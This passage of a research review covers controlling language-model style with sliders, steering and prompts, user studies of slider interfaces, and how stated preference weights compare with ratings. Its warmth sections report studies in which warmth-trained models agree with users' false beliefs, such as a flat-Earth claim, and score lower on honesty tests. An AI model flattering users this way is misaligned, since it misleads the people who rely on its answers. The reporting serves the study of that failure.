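- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Here it is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.
- Orthogonality measures side effects. It is the movement at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total movement, or 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

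They sent 2,048 requests to models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality, at 0.72, almost the same as in the example. Even its typical rewrite therefore moved about as far sideways as toward the goal. Its median steering error was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for a baseline that picks levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.46 for the 70B version, but size made little difference to side effects. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

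The side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing, where difficult texts also tend to be formal. When asked to make a text harder to read without changing its formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal. Its median steering error was 0.40 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.54 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. A user is therefore less likely to get a difficult text in casual language than one in formal language. Reward models have a similar problem with correlated attribute scores, but here the problem arises in the writing instead of the scoring.

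Chang and colleagues tried three remedies. One of them, rewording the prompt, improved calibration but did not reduce side effects. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best wording left out the instruction to keep everything else unchanged and added advice on how to make each change. It lowered median miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44. Some miscalibration is unavoidable in this test because "slightly" doesn't specify an exact amount.

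Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error also helped. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.40, slightly better than GPT-4.1's 0.43 with one. Small models can therefore produce rewrites that fit the request, but rarely on the first attempt. Finding them this way takes a lot of compute, because each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.03.

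The third remedy was reinforcement learning with the steering error as a penalty. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler task with only two attributes, difficulty and formality, where each request changed one and left the other alone. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
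| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| After training | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Training reduced the steering error by 60%, entirely through better calibration. Side effects got slightly worse. The untrained model had few side effects partly because it changed the texts so little, and it copied 13% of them word for word. Because a model that changes nothing has no side effects, orthogonality, which measures side effects, means little unless it is read together with miscalibration. When the team penalized side effects alone, orthogonality fell to 0.03 but miscalibration rose to 1.46, which means that the model's error was larger than the requested change.

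Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes. Before training, orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.11 higher when the requested changes went in opposite directions than when they went in the same direction. After training, the difference was almost zero, which they interpret as better independent control. But the gap closed mainly because the easier same-direction requests got worse, from 0.22 to 0.32, while opposite-direction requests improved only from 0.33 to 0.32.

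### The working range of a steering slider

The size of activation steering's effect depends on a strength that has no natural unit. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) tested how five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters respond to changes in this strength. They built five sliders for everyday recommendations, such as budget to luxury and child-friendly to adult. They asked each model 30 real user questions, such as which restaurants in San Francisco are best, at strengths between −30 and 30.

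They measured the luxury slider's effect by comparing the answers with Yelp reviews. A language model converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They calculated the effect as each answer's similarity to reviews of expensive places minus its similarity to reviews of cheap ones.

Strong steering can also make text incoherent, so the researchers adjusted for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text:

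adjusted effect = (effect at this strength − effect at 0) / (perplexity at this strength / perplexity at 0).

If steering doubles the perplexity, the adjusted effect is half as large. In all five models, the adjusted effect rose almost linearly with steering strength within a working range and dropped outside that range.

| Model | Approximate working range |
|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B | −10 to 10 |
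| Qwen2.5-7B | −10 to 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −30 to 30 |
| Mistral-7B | −30 to 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −30 to 30 |

A strength of 20 works for Mistral-7B but is too much for Qwen2.5-7B, although the two models are the same size, so developers have to find each model's range by experiment. For the last three models, the working range covers every strength tested, so the true range may be wider. In Bo and colleagues' chatbot, the slider runs from −100 to 100, and the program converts its position to a strength within the working range, so users can't make the model incoherent and never see the strength itself.

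At a strength of 0, the midpoint of such a slider, the models' answers already leaned toward tourist attractions and activities for adults, so someone who wants family outings has to move the age slider just to get an even mix.

The near-linear response is also an average over 30 short answers. When 14 people used a slider in real conversations with Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the slider's position and the measured effect was 0.54, so the position accounted for about 29% of the variation in the effect. The questions differed, and people could also type what they wanted, so not all of the remaining variation is a failure of the slider.

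Bo and colleagues tested two sliders at once only for cuisine and age, whose directions overlapped least. Each attribute changed with its own slider, though the effects weakened a little when both were set high. This is the easiest case, because sliders whose directions overlap more would interfere more. People who used DimSteer noticed side effects of this kind.

Steering may also introduce factual errors when the user only wants different recommendations. In one sample answer, with the sliders set toward adults and American food, Mistral-7B recommended The Slanted Door, a Vietnamese restaurant in San Francisco, for its "contemporary American dishes". A model of this size could make the same mistake without steering, so this one example is weak evidence.

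### Warmth and accuracy

The best evidence that changing a model's style can affect its factual accuracy comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

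The researchers then gave the original and warm models questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. Some versions added a personal remark, such as the user saying they felt down, or a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
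| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between them may not mean much. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of the plain questions, depending on the model and the test. Warmth training increased these error rates by an average of 60% in relative terms. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increases on plain questions are 8.6 points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge.

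In one of the paper's examples, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathizes and tells them they're right.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were 16% shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' results ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer, so fine-tuning on these conversations didn't by itself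 cause the warm models' extra errors.

### Was it the warmth or the training data?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that fine-tuning on chat conversations makes models worse at factual tests whatever the tone, because the tests look so different from the conversations. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations from the source that Ibrahim and colleagues used. One version of the data kept the original responses, and another rewrote them in a warm tone.

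Training on the original responses lowered test scores as much as training on the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either set of responses. Across the three models and the tests of misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine, the version trained on warm responses scored higher in four of nine comparisons, lower in four and the same in one.

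This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy without any added warmth, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmless. The paper responds to an earlier version of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). That version already included cold training for two models, which lost little or no accuracy. Neutral training is a cleaner comparison, since a cold style might improve accuracy and so hide damage done by the training data. But the cold training used larger models and about a tenth as many conversations, so there may have been less damage to hide.

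The tests also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues collected free-text answers, while Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for misconceptions and medicine, which leave little room for a warm tone to soften a correction. On their sycophancy test, the untrained models already agreed with the user about 95% of the time, so warmth could not have raised that rate much.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. In one version, every response was warm. In the other, responses were direct for math, firm when the user held a mistaken view, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most scores now changed little, which supports their point about the data. The exception was MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

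| Honesty score on MASK | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Warm tone for every task | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Tone matched to the task | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Training for warmth everywhere lowered honesty in all three models. The table isn't conclusive, because this experiment had no neutral version and, in the first experiment, the warm models were more honest on MASK than those trained on the original responses. It does suggest that a model can lose less honesty if it is warm only where warmth is useful. A single warmth slider doesn't let the user limit warmth to those situations.

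### Written instructions and product settings

Changing a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so differences in training data can't explain the results. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its general-knowledge score fell from 0.73 to 0.62. As they increased the requested warmth in steps, its math score fell steadily from 0.92 to 0.85. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts prevented nearly all of the math loss and gave the best general-knowledge score of any prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, the general warmth instruction lowered the medical-reasoning score from 0.43 to 0.22 but raised the math score from 0.39 to 0.65. The researchers suspect that the long prompt helped this model reason.

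Ibrahim and colleagues also tried instructing models to be warm, which reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than training them to be warm. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, both when users stated false beliefs. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task.

Asking for accuracy also has side effects. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction made every model less sycophantic, but seven also failed more often to validate the user when validation was warranted. About half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test of four assistants, an accuracy instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two. A user who turns warmth down to get more honest answers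 may therefore also lose warranted reassurance.

None of these studies tested a setting in a consumer product, and there seems to be no published test of this kind for ChatGPT's warmth menu. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality in 2025 because it had made the model more sycophantic, but that update applied to everyone and wasn't a user setting. The experiments with written instructions are probably the closest comparison, since the menu's options read like short instructions. OpenAI may have trained its models to keep warmth separate from agreement, which could make the effect smaller than in these experiments. Anyone with an account could check by asking the same factual questions at Less, Default and More, with and without a false belief in the prompt, and counting the errors.

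## Are sliders easier to use than written instructions?

A slider with side effects can still be useful if it is easier than typing "a bit warmer, but keep it short". Bo and colleagues compared a preference slider with typed prompts and inferred preferences. Only a few other studies, all small, compare sliders with typing. Those small studies suggest that sliders make it easier to adjust tone and style, but the evidence that the resulting text is better is weak, and many participants wanted to be able to type as well.

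### Less effort, but no clear preference

The largest differences come from Mallavarapu and Gu's October 2026 study of DimSteer, the writing tool that turns the main ways a model's drafts vary into sliders. Sixteen people experienced in writing prompts revised five short texts in DimSteer and the same five in an ordinary chat window. Four texts were the same for everyone, including a description of a night market and an urgent Slack message about a crash, and each participant chose the fifth. For the Slack message, DimSteer offered sliders for urgency, formality and directness.

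Half the participants started with each interface. Qwen3.5-4B wrote the text in both, so a difference between models can't explain the results. Participants revised each text until they were satisfied, then rated each interface from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Chat | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median) | 5 | 2 |
| Minutes per task (mean) | 5.7 | 3.2 |
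| Revisions per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Perceived success (median) | 6 | 6 |

All 16 participants were faster with the sliders and found them less mentally demanding. They made slightly more revisions with the sliders, but each revision took roughly 43 seconds, compared with 98 with written instructions. Participants' ratings of their own success did not differ reliably between the two methods, and only the participants judged the finished texts.

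Fourteen participants said the sliders took less effort. Eleven preferred them overall and five preferred the chat window, but a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five if people had no preference. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with chat. They split eight to eight on which interface they would rather use for their own writing.

One likely reason is that the researchers told participants to rely on the sliders, although DimSteer also accepts typed instructions. This isolated the effect of the sliders, but it also took away typing, which some participants valued most. One who preferred chat wrote, "I have the freedom to explain what exactly I want". Several asked for both sliders and typing.

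The choice of model may have made written instructions look harder to use than they usually are. A 4-billion-parameter model probably follows them less well than the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. People might need fewer attempts with those larger models.

### Would people have asked for the same changes?

Sliders can also show people options they hadn't considered. All 16 participants agreed that DimSteer's sliders covered things they wanted to adjust. Fifteen also agreed that they would not have thought of these changes if they had been typing instructions, and one was neutral.

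These answers probably overstate how much was new to participants, who gave a single rating for all the tasks after using the sliders. Before seeing the sliders for a text, they had written down what they wanted to change, and some had already described a slider's attribute in other words. One wanted "more seriousness" and recognized it in the formality slider. Another wanted a message "more straight to the point" and chose directness. Either phrase would have worked as a typed instruction. The clearest discovery came from a participant who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable, had no word for it, and liked a slider called "Dissonance".

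A month earlier, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, had asked eight people which "magic sliders" they would like for 20 writing prompts. The top two dimensions their method found for each prompt matched something people had requested 73% of the time. The matching was loose, since "sarcasm" and "cynicism" counted as the same request. Even so, people can apparently name many of these dimensions when asked to list sliders. The DimSteer participants may have thought they would have missed such dimensions in a chat window because nobody asks them for a list there.

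In a follow-up to the DimSteer study, eight new people saw only the slider names for the four shared texts, next to names suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna. Each source received 96 judgments.

| Source of the names | Useful | Useful, and they would have thought of it | Useful but unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DimSteer | 78 | 50 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81 | 65 | 16 |

People in the follow-up said they would have thought of nearly two thirds of DimSteer's useful dimensions themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the near-unanimous answer in the main study, although the participants and questions were different. DimSteer produced more surprising dimensions than the language model, and people preferred its set of names in 21 of 32 choices. But they never moved a slider, so we can't tell from the follow-up which set would have been easier to use.

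The main study had no condition with hand-picked sliders. If a designer had chosen formality, urgency and directness for the Slack message, effort might have fallen just as much. So even if sliders help, it is uncertain whether discovering them automatically adds any benefit.

Automatic discovery also depends on the model. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35% of the top dimensions matched a request, because this model's answers varied more in structure than in style. The method also starts from random samples, so it can offer somewhat different sliders each time for the same prompt. With Qwen3.5-4B, a dimension reappeared among the top two in 82.5% of comparisons between runs.

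### What people put on a slider

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) presents a system that turns phrases in a user's prompt into controls such as sliders. In "write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", the word "funny" can become a slider and the number 3 a counter. Users can select the phrases themselves or let a language model find them.

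The slider multiplies the effect that the phrase has on each next token t:

log π_new(t) = log π(t | without phrase) + λ × [ log π(t | with phrase) − log π(t | without phrase) ] + constant.

The slider sets the strength of an instruction, λ, rather than a target level or an attribute weight. The phrase has no effect at λ = 0 and its ordinary effect at λ = 1, and the slider goes up to 3. Suppose the next token begins either a joke or a plain statement, and including "funny" doubles the odds of a joke from 1:4 to 1:2. At λ = 3 the odds double three times, to 2:1, so the probability of a joke rises from 20% without the phrase to 67%.

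Twelve daily users of language models compared this system with a chat window that used the same model, Qwen3-8B. They created 530 controls across assigned tasks and their own writing.

| What the control changed | Slider | On/off toggle | Dropdown menu | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 143 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Length | 53 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Format | 46 | 34 | 11 | 11 |
| Content | 33 | 83 | 30 | 3 |
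| Audience | 2 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

Tone comes in degrees, so nearly nine in ten tone controls were sliders. Audiences are separate options, and people almost always chose them from a menu. The automatic parser proposes a type of control for each phrase, so the table partly reflects the parser's suggestions. How often people adjusted the controls is better evidence of what they found useful. On average, they adjusted each slider 2.4 times and each other control 0.4 times.

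Eleven of the 12 found it hard to convey the degree of an attribute in words. One said of a typed request for a shorter text, "I wanted 50%, but it compressed to 20%".

A slider allows finer changes than written instructions, but users can't tell how text set to 1.5 on "professional" will sound until they have seen an example. One participant had to "test the maximum first" before the middle values made sense. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing sample text for both ends of each slider, which would spare users some of this testing.

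Five of the 12 participants still edited the prompt directly when no control covered what they wanted. Eight preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, where setting up controls is extra work. Four pointed out that deleting a phrase can be as easy as switching off its toggle. Eleven preferred the controls for writing in which style matters most.

### Matching a given text

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the controls helped people reach a goal. They gave participants sample texts to reproduce, such as a formal, apologetic email to a client in short paragraphs. Raters who didn't know which interface had been used then checked each text against four requirements. Texts written with the controls met 3.61 requirements on average, compared with 3.31 for texts written in the chat window. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.036). Unlike the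 chat window, the system with controls also had a version history and highlighted the words each control had affected, so the sliders may account for only part of the difference.

People can also type a number instead of moving a slider. In a test without participants, the researchers compared their sliders with instructions such as "formality: 2/7" for 35 attributes. A language model rated how strongly the output showed each attribute, also on a seven-point scale. Ideally, raising the setting by one step would raise the rating by one point.

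| Setting | Change in rating per step, slider | Change in rating per step, typed number |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| One attribute at a time | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Three attributes at once | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Warmth | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Friendliness | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The sliders had a stronger effect on most attributes, but typed numbers worked better for warmth and friendliness, which are among the attributes most likely to appear in a consumer product. Both methods had weaker effects when three attributes changed at once. The test used much more extreme slider strengths than the system's users get, so it is more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting what one slider step does in practice.

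### Levels that people can tell apart

The sliders in both writing tools set strengths, but the one tested in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, June 2026) set a target level. Sixteen people, mostly from science and engineering, spent 15 minutes exploring unfamiliar topics in a chat window and 15 minutes in one with a slider attached to every answer. The slider had five levels of complexity, and GPT-5 mini rewrote the same material for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher.

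Thirteen participants liked the flexibility. Seven used follow-up prompts to describe the complexity they wanted, including four who hadn't yet seen the slider and so wanted this control without anyone suggesting it. The study relied on interviews and did not measure effort or time, so its result can't be compared directly with DimSteer's.

The main complaint was that the levels were too similar. Ten participants wanted clearer differences, and six said some neighboring levels felt much the same. When lowering the complexity, all 16 participants wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter answer.

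Panigrahi and August then checked whether models could produce five levels that met these expectations. Each model wrote five versions of the answer to each of 98 scientific questions. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones, information as the number of separate facts, and length in characters. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each measure rose at all four steps from the lowest level to the highest.

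| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46 | 33 | 87 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 43 | 100 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 24 | 99 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13 | 14 | 77 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 32 | 98 | 3 |

If jargon went up or down at random at each of the four steps, it would rise at all of them about 6% of the time. The best model did far better than that but still failed on more than half of the questions. Only length rose reliably, so a user who moved the slider up could count on a longer answer but not a more technical one.

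The choice of levels is part of the problem, since it isn't obvious how an answer for a senior PhD student should differ from one for a postdoc. When the audiences ranged from a child to an expert, the best result for jargon rose to 80% and the best for all three measures rose to 34%. Fewer levels, spaced further apart, might serve users better than five close ones. The researchers tested these models between November 2025 and January 2026, and newer ones may separate the levels more reliably.

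### The cost of each added slider

None of these three studies varied the number of sliders. The best evidence on its effect comes from image generation. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) had 138 people recreate a target face by moving 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 or 10 unlabeled sliders.

Each added slider increased the number of actions by about 19% and the time per task by about 23 seconds, and the finished faces matched their targets less well. After every task, participants rated how well they understood the sliders, how confident they felt, and how easy it was to decide which slider to move and how far. Each added slider cut the odds of a higher rating by about a third on all four questions. Someone with a 50% chance of giving a favorable rating with one slider would have a 39% chance with two and about a 15% chance with five.

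Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once. They consider this limit cautious because clearly labeled sliders should be easier to use. The task was also harder than ordinary writing, since participants had to set every slider correctly, while someone revising an email can ignore the ones they don't need. All participants started with few sliders and moved to more, so fatigue may explain some of the decline, although practice should have had the opposite effect.

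In half of the tasks, each slider showed five small preview images. With these previews, people made fewer moves and overshot the target less often, but they were not reliably faster or more accurate, perhaps because looking at the previews took time. Previews of text would presumably take longer still, because people have to read them. DimSteer shows sample passages for both ends of each slider and can highlight what changed in the draft. Thirteen of its 16 users turned the highlighting on. They had reason to check the changes, since their median rating of whether the sliders changed only what their labels described was 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above neutral.

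People can cope with more than five sliders if they don't have to move them all. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 participants a chatbot with eight labeled personality sliders, such as vibrancy and subservience, each with five levels. Participants could set all eight before a conversation but could change only one per message during it. They valued the control and reported more trust in the chatbot. The study compared kinds of conversation, such as talking through stress or a nightmare, rather than interfaces, so it doesn't show whether typed instructions would have satisfied participants equally well.

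### Did people choose the right setting?

These studies measure effort, control and discovery. *GANSlider* and Zhang and colleagues' matching task gave participants a goal, so they never had to decide what they wanted. Participants in the DimSteer and complexity studies made that decision themselves, but nobody checked whether a different setting would have suited them better. Someone who finishes in three minutes instead of six may have found the right tone sooner or accepted the first draft that seemed good enough.

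Zhang and colleagues' system can add suggested preferences, such as a tone or a format, to a short prompt. Of 24 first prompts, 22 included such suggestions, and participants left them unchanged in 17. All 12 participants valued the feature, but it is just as hard to tell here whether they recognized what they wanted or went along with reasonable suggestions they would never have missed.

The results may also not apply to attribute weights, because none of these sliders set a weight. When a slider sets a target level or a strength, people can learn what it does by moving it and watching the text change, but this is harder when it sets a weight. In the earlier example with responses A and B, a user who tried both ends of the helpfulness slider would see both answers, but not the point at which one replaces the other.

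## Do the weights people state match what they reward?

To check the weight a person says they give an attribute, researchers usually work out what weights would have produced that person's judgments and compare them with the stated weight. Psychologists have done this for more than fifty years. Researchers have only recently done it with judgments of AI answers, and only two datasets allow a close look.

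### Inferring weights from judgments

Suppose someone rates four answers from 0 to 100. An answer that is neither helpful nor brief gets 20, one that is only brief gets 50, one that is only helpful gets 60, and one that is both gets 90. Helpfulness adds 40 points and brevity adds 30, so the inferred weights are 40/70 and 30/70, or about 0.57 and 0.43. If this person had reported weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for brevity, they would have overstated how much helpfulness counts in their ratings.

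Real ratings don't fit this neatly, so researchers use linear regression, which finds the weights whose predicted ratings come closest to the actual ones. The attributes also have to vary separately across the answers. If the person had seen only the second and third answers, the 10-point difference between them would fit weights of 70 and 60 just as well as 40 and 30. Regression has similar trouble with attributes that rise and fall together, as many attributes of AI answers do.

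*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines results on 259 tasks from 78 papers that analyze judgments with linear models of this kind. On average, people's judgments were fairly accurate. But a doctor who judges patients well may still be unable to report how much weight they gave each symptom.

The weights people report usually only partly match the weights inferred from their judgments. In a 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people overestimate how much they rely on minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. Someone with this tendency would set attribute sliders too evenly.

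People are better at recognizing their weights than at stating them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, showed participants sets of weights inferred from several people's judgments, and many could pick out their own. A designer could therefore let people choose among ready-made profiles instead of asking them for numbers.

The evidence from doctors is less encouraging. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from descriptions of their own and their colleagues' policies. They recognized their stated policy no better than the one inferred from their decisions. In a second study, 30 doctors rated how much each piece of information influenced them. Their ratings resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected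 their prescriptions. People may know what they pay attention to but mistake it for what influences them. A reader who carefully checks the facts in an answer could then report that accuracy matters most, even if length affects their rating more.

### When people know their weights well

A much larger recent test found that people knew their own weights better. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two movies, each described in a table of nine attributes. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The correlation between the weights a person reported and those inferred from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. The researchers also described the homes task to 147 decision scientists,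 who predicted an average correlation of 0.44.

About half of the people who chose homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also reported their weights more accurately than observers guessed them, even though the observers saw all the choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that participants weren't just inferring their weights from their choices.

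Morris and colleagues criticize studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone uses a weighted sum. Only 40% of their participants did. The others took shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Sliders with finely graded weights may therefore require distinctions that many people don't make.

Reporting weights accurately was easier in these studies than it would be for someone using an AI assistant. The tables named every attribute, while an assistant's answers don't come with their attribute scores. The instructions also told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Participants reported their weights after making 100 choices, but users often set a slider before they see any answers.

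A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less agreement. It also used nine attributes, with 27 choices between foods. The attribute people ranked highest matched the one their choices implied was most important for only 12.9% of 471 participants. But 27 choices are few for inferring nine weights, so many of the mismatches may come from errors in the inferred weights rather than in what people reported.

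### Why importance depends on the range

A question about an attribute's importance can also leave out how far apart its worst and best levels are, which people need to know to answer it. When scores run from 0 to 1, an attribute's weight is the value of going from its worst level to its best, so the weight should grow as that gap grows.

Suppose a user would give up one point of helpfulness, on a 10-point scale, to save 50 words. If an assistant's answers range from 50 to 400 words, the full range of length is worth 7 points of helpfulness and the full range of helpfulness is worth 10, so the weights should be 10/17 (0.59) for helpfulness and 7/17 (0.41) for brevity. If another assistant's answers range from 50 to 100 words, the full range of length is worth only 1 point, so the weights should be 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.09 for brevity.

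If asked how important brevity is, this user might well give the same answer for both assistants. But with a brevity weight of 0.41, the second assistant would give up to 7 points of helpfulness to save 50 words. Von Nitzsch and Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their importance ratings far too little when the range changes. This is understandable, since a general question about importance doesn't include a range.

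In swing weighting, the user rates the change in each attribute from its worst level to its best. The user first imagines an answer at the worst level on every attribute, which for the second assistant is a useless answer of 100 words. The user then chooses which attribute to raise to its best level first, and that change, or swing, gets 100 points. If the user picks helpfulness and gives the cut from 100 to 50 words 10 points, dividing each score by the total of 110 gives the correct weights of 0.91 and 0.09.

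Swing weighting works only if people think about the ranges when they assign the points. Fischer found in 1995 that swing weights respond to the range more than importance ratings do, but less than weights derived from asking people directly how much of one attribute they would trade for another.

### Importance sliders and ratings in PRISM

The closest test on AI answers uses data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey about what they wanted from AI. They used sliders running from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree" to rate statements about several attributes, such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The sliders recorded a number from 0 to 100, which participants didn't see.

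Most participants then had about six conversations, some on any topic and some about their values or a controversial issue. Up to four different models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect", again without seeing the underlying 1 to 100 scale. After the conversation, participants rated how well their favorite of these opening answers had done on the same attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these later ratings and the survey sliders.

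In October 2026, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the data to compare stated importance with the weights implied by people's ratings. They analyzed 29,347 first answers rated by 1,396 participants. A program measured 12 features of each answer. Seven were rough measures of the attributes on the sliders, and five were features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length. Their regression has the form

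rating = conversation average + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + effects of model and screen position + error,

where each x is a feature's difference from its average in that conversation, in standard deviations, and each β is the feature's weight in rating points.

The regression compares only answers that the same person rated after the same prompt. A generous rater or an easy question raises all the ratings in a conversation, so neither affects the weights. The regression also adjusts for which model wrote each answer, because a popular model might happen to write long answers.

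| Attribute or feature | Average stated importance | What the program measured | Weight in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90 | Similarity to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Factuality | 89 | Numbers and capitalized words | −0.51 |
| Fluency | 87 | Absence of defects such as cut-off endings | 1.58 |
| Safety | 81 | Phrases that urge caution | 0.05 |
| Several viewpoints | 76 | Phrases that introduce other views | 0.65 |
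| Creativity | 70 | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflecting the user's values | 54 | Similarity to the user's self-description | 0.83 |
| Length | Not asked | Number of words (logarithm) | 5.56 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | Not asked | Phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Not asked | Number of such lines (logarithm) | 1.93 |

Length had the largest weight. The other two features the survey left out, positive sentiment and phrases that praise or validate the user, had weights near zero. Together, the five features the survey left out explained slightly more of the differences in ratings within conversations than the seven measures of the named attributes.

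Some of the weight on length could come from differences between models that the adjustment missed. But later in each conversation, participants rated pairs of answers from the same model and still tended to prefer the longer one, though the weight was smaller, at 1.84 points.

### Does higher importance mean a higher weight?

These averages don't show whether people who state different priorities also reward different things. To test that, Chen and colleagues let each person's weight depend on the slider:

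weight on attribute k for person i = βₖ + γₖ × (stated importance of k for person i).

They first standardized each person's importance ratings using that person's own average and spread, since many people rated nearly everything as important. If β is 2 and γ is 0.5, someone who rates the attribute one standard deviation above their own average gives it a weight of 2.5, and someone who rates it one standard deviation below gives it 1.5.

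The average γ across the seven attributes was 0.09, which is not reliably different from zero (p = 0.30), and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was only 0.25. For comparison, the weight on length rose by 1.38 points when the prompt was one standard deviation longer. Helpfulness showed the clearest sign of a match. People who rated it as more important gave more weight to similarity to the prompt, but in the main analysis this result was not statistically significant after correcting for testing seven attributes.

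The researchers then replaced the program's measures with other people's perceptions. They scored each of the 21 models on each attribute based on how a random half of the participants perceived it. They then tested whether people in the other half who prioritized an attribute gave higher ratings to the models that scored well on it.

They did. In an analysis that included both kinds of measures, their average γ was 0.85, while γ for the text measures was 0.00. A third measure, which combined all 12 text features to predict people's perceptions, had a γ of 0.33, but its differences from the other two weren't statistically reliable.

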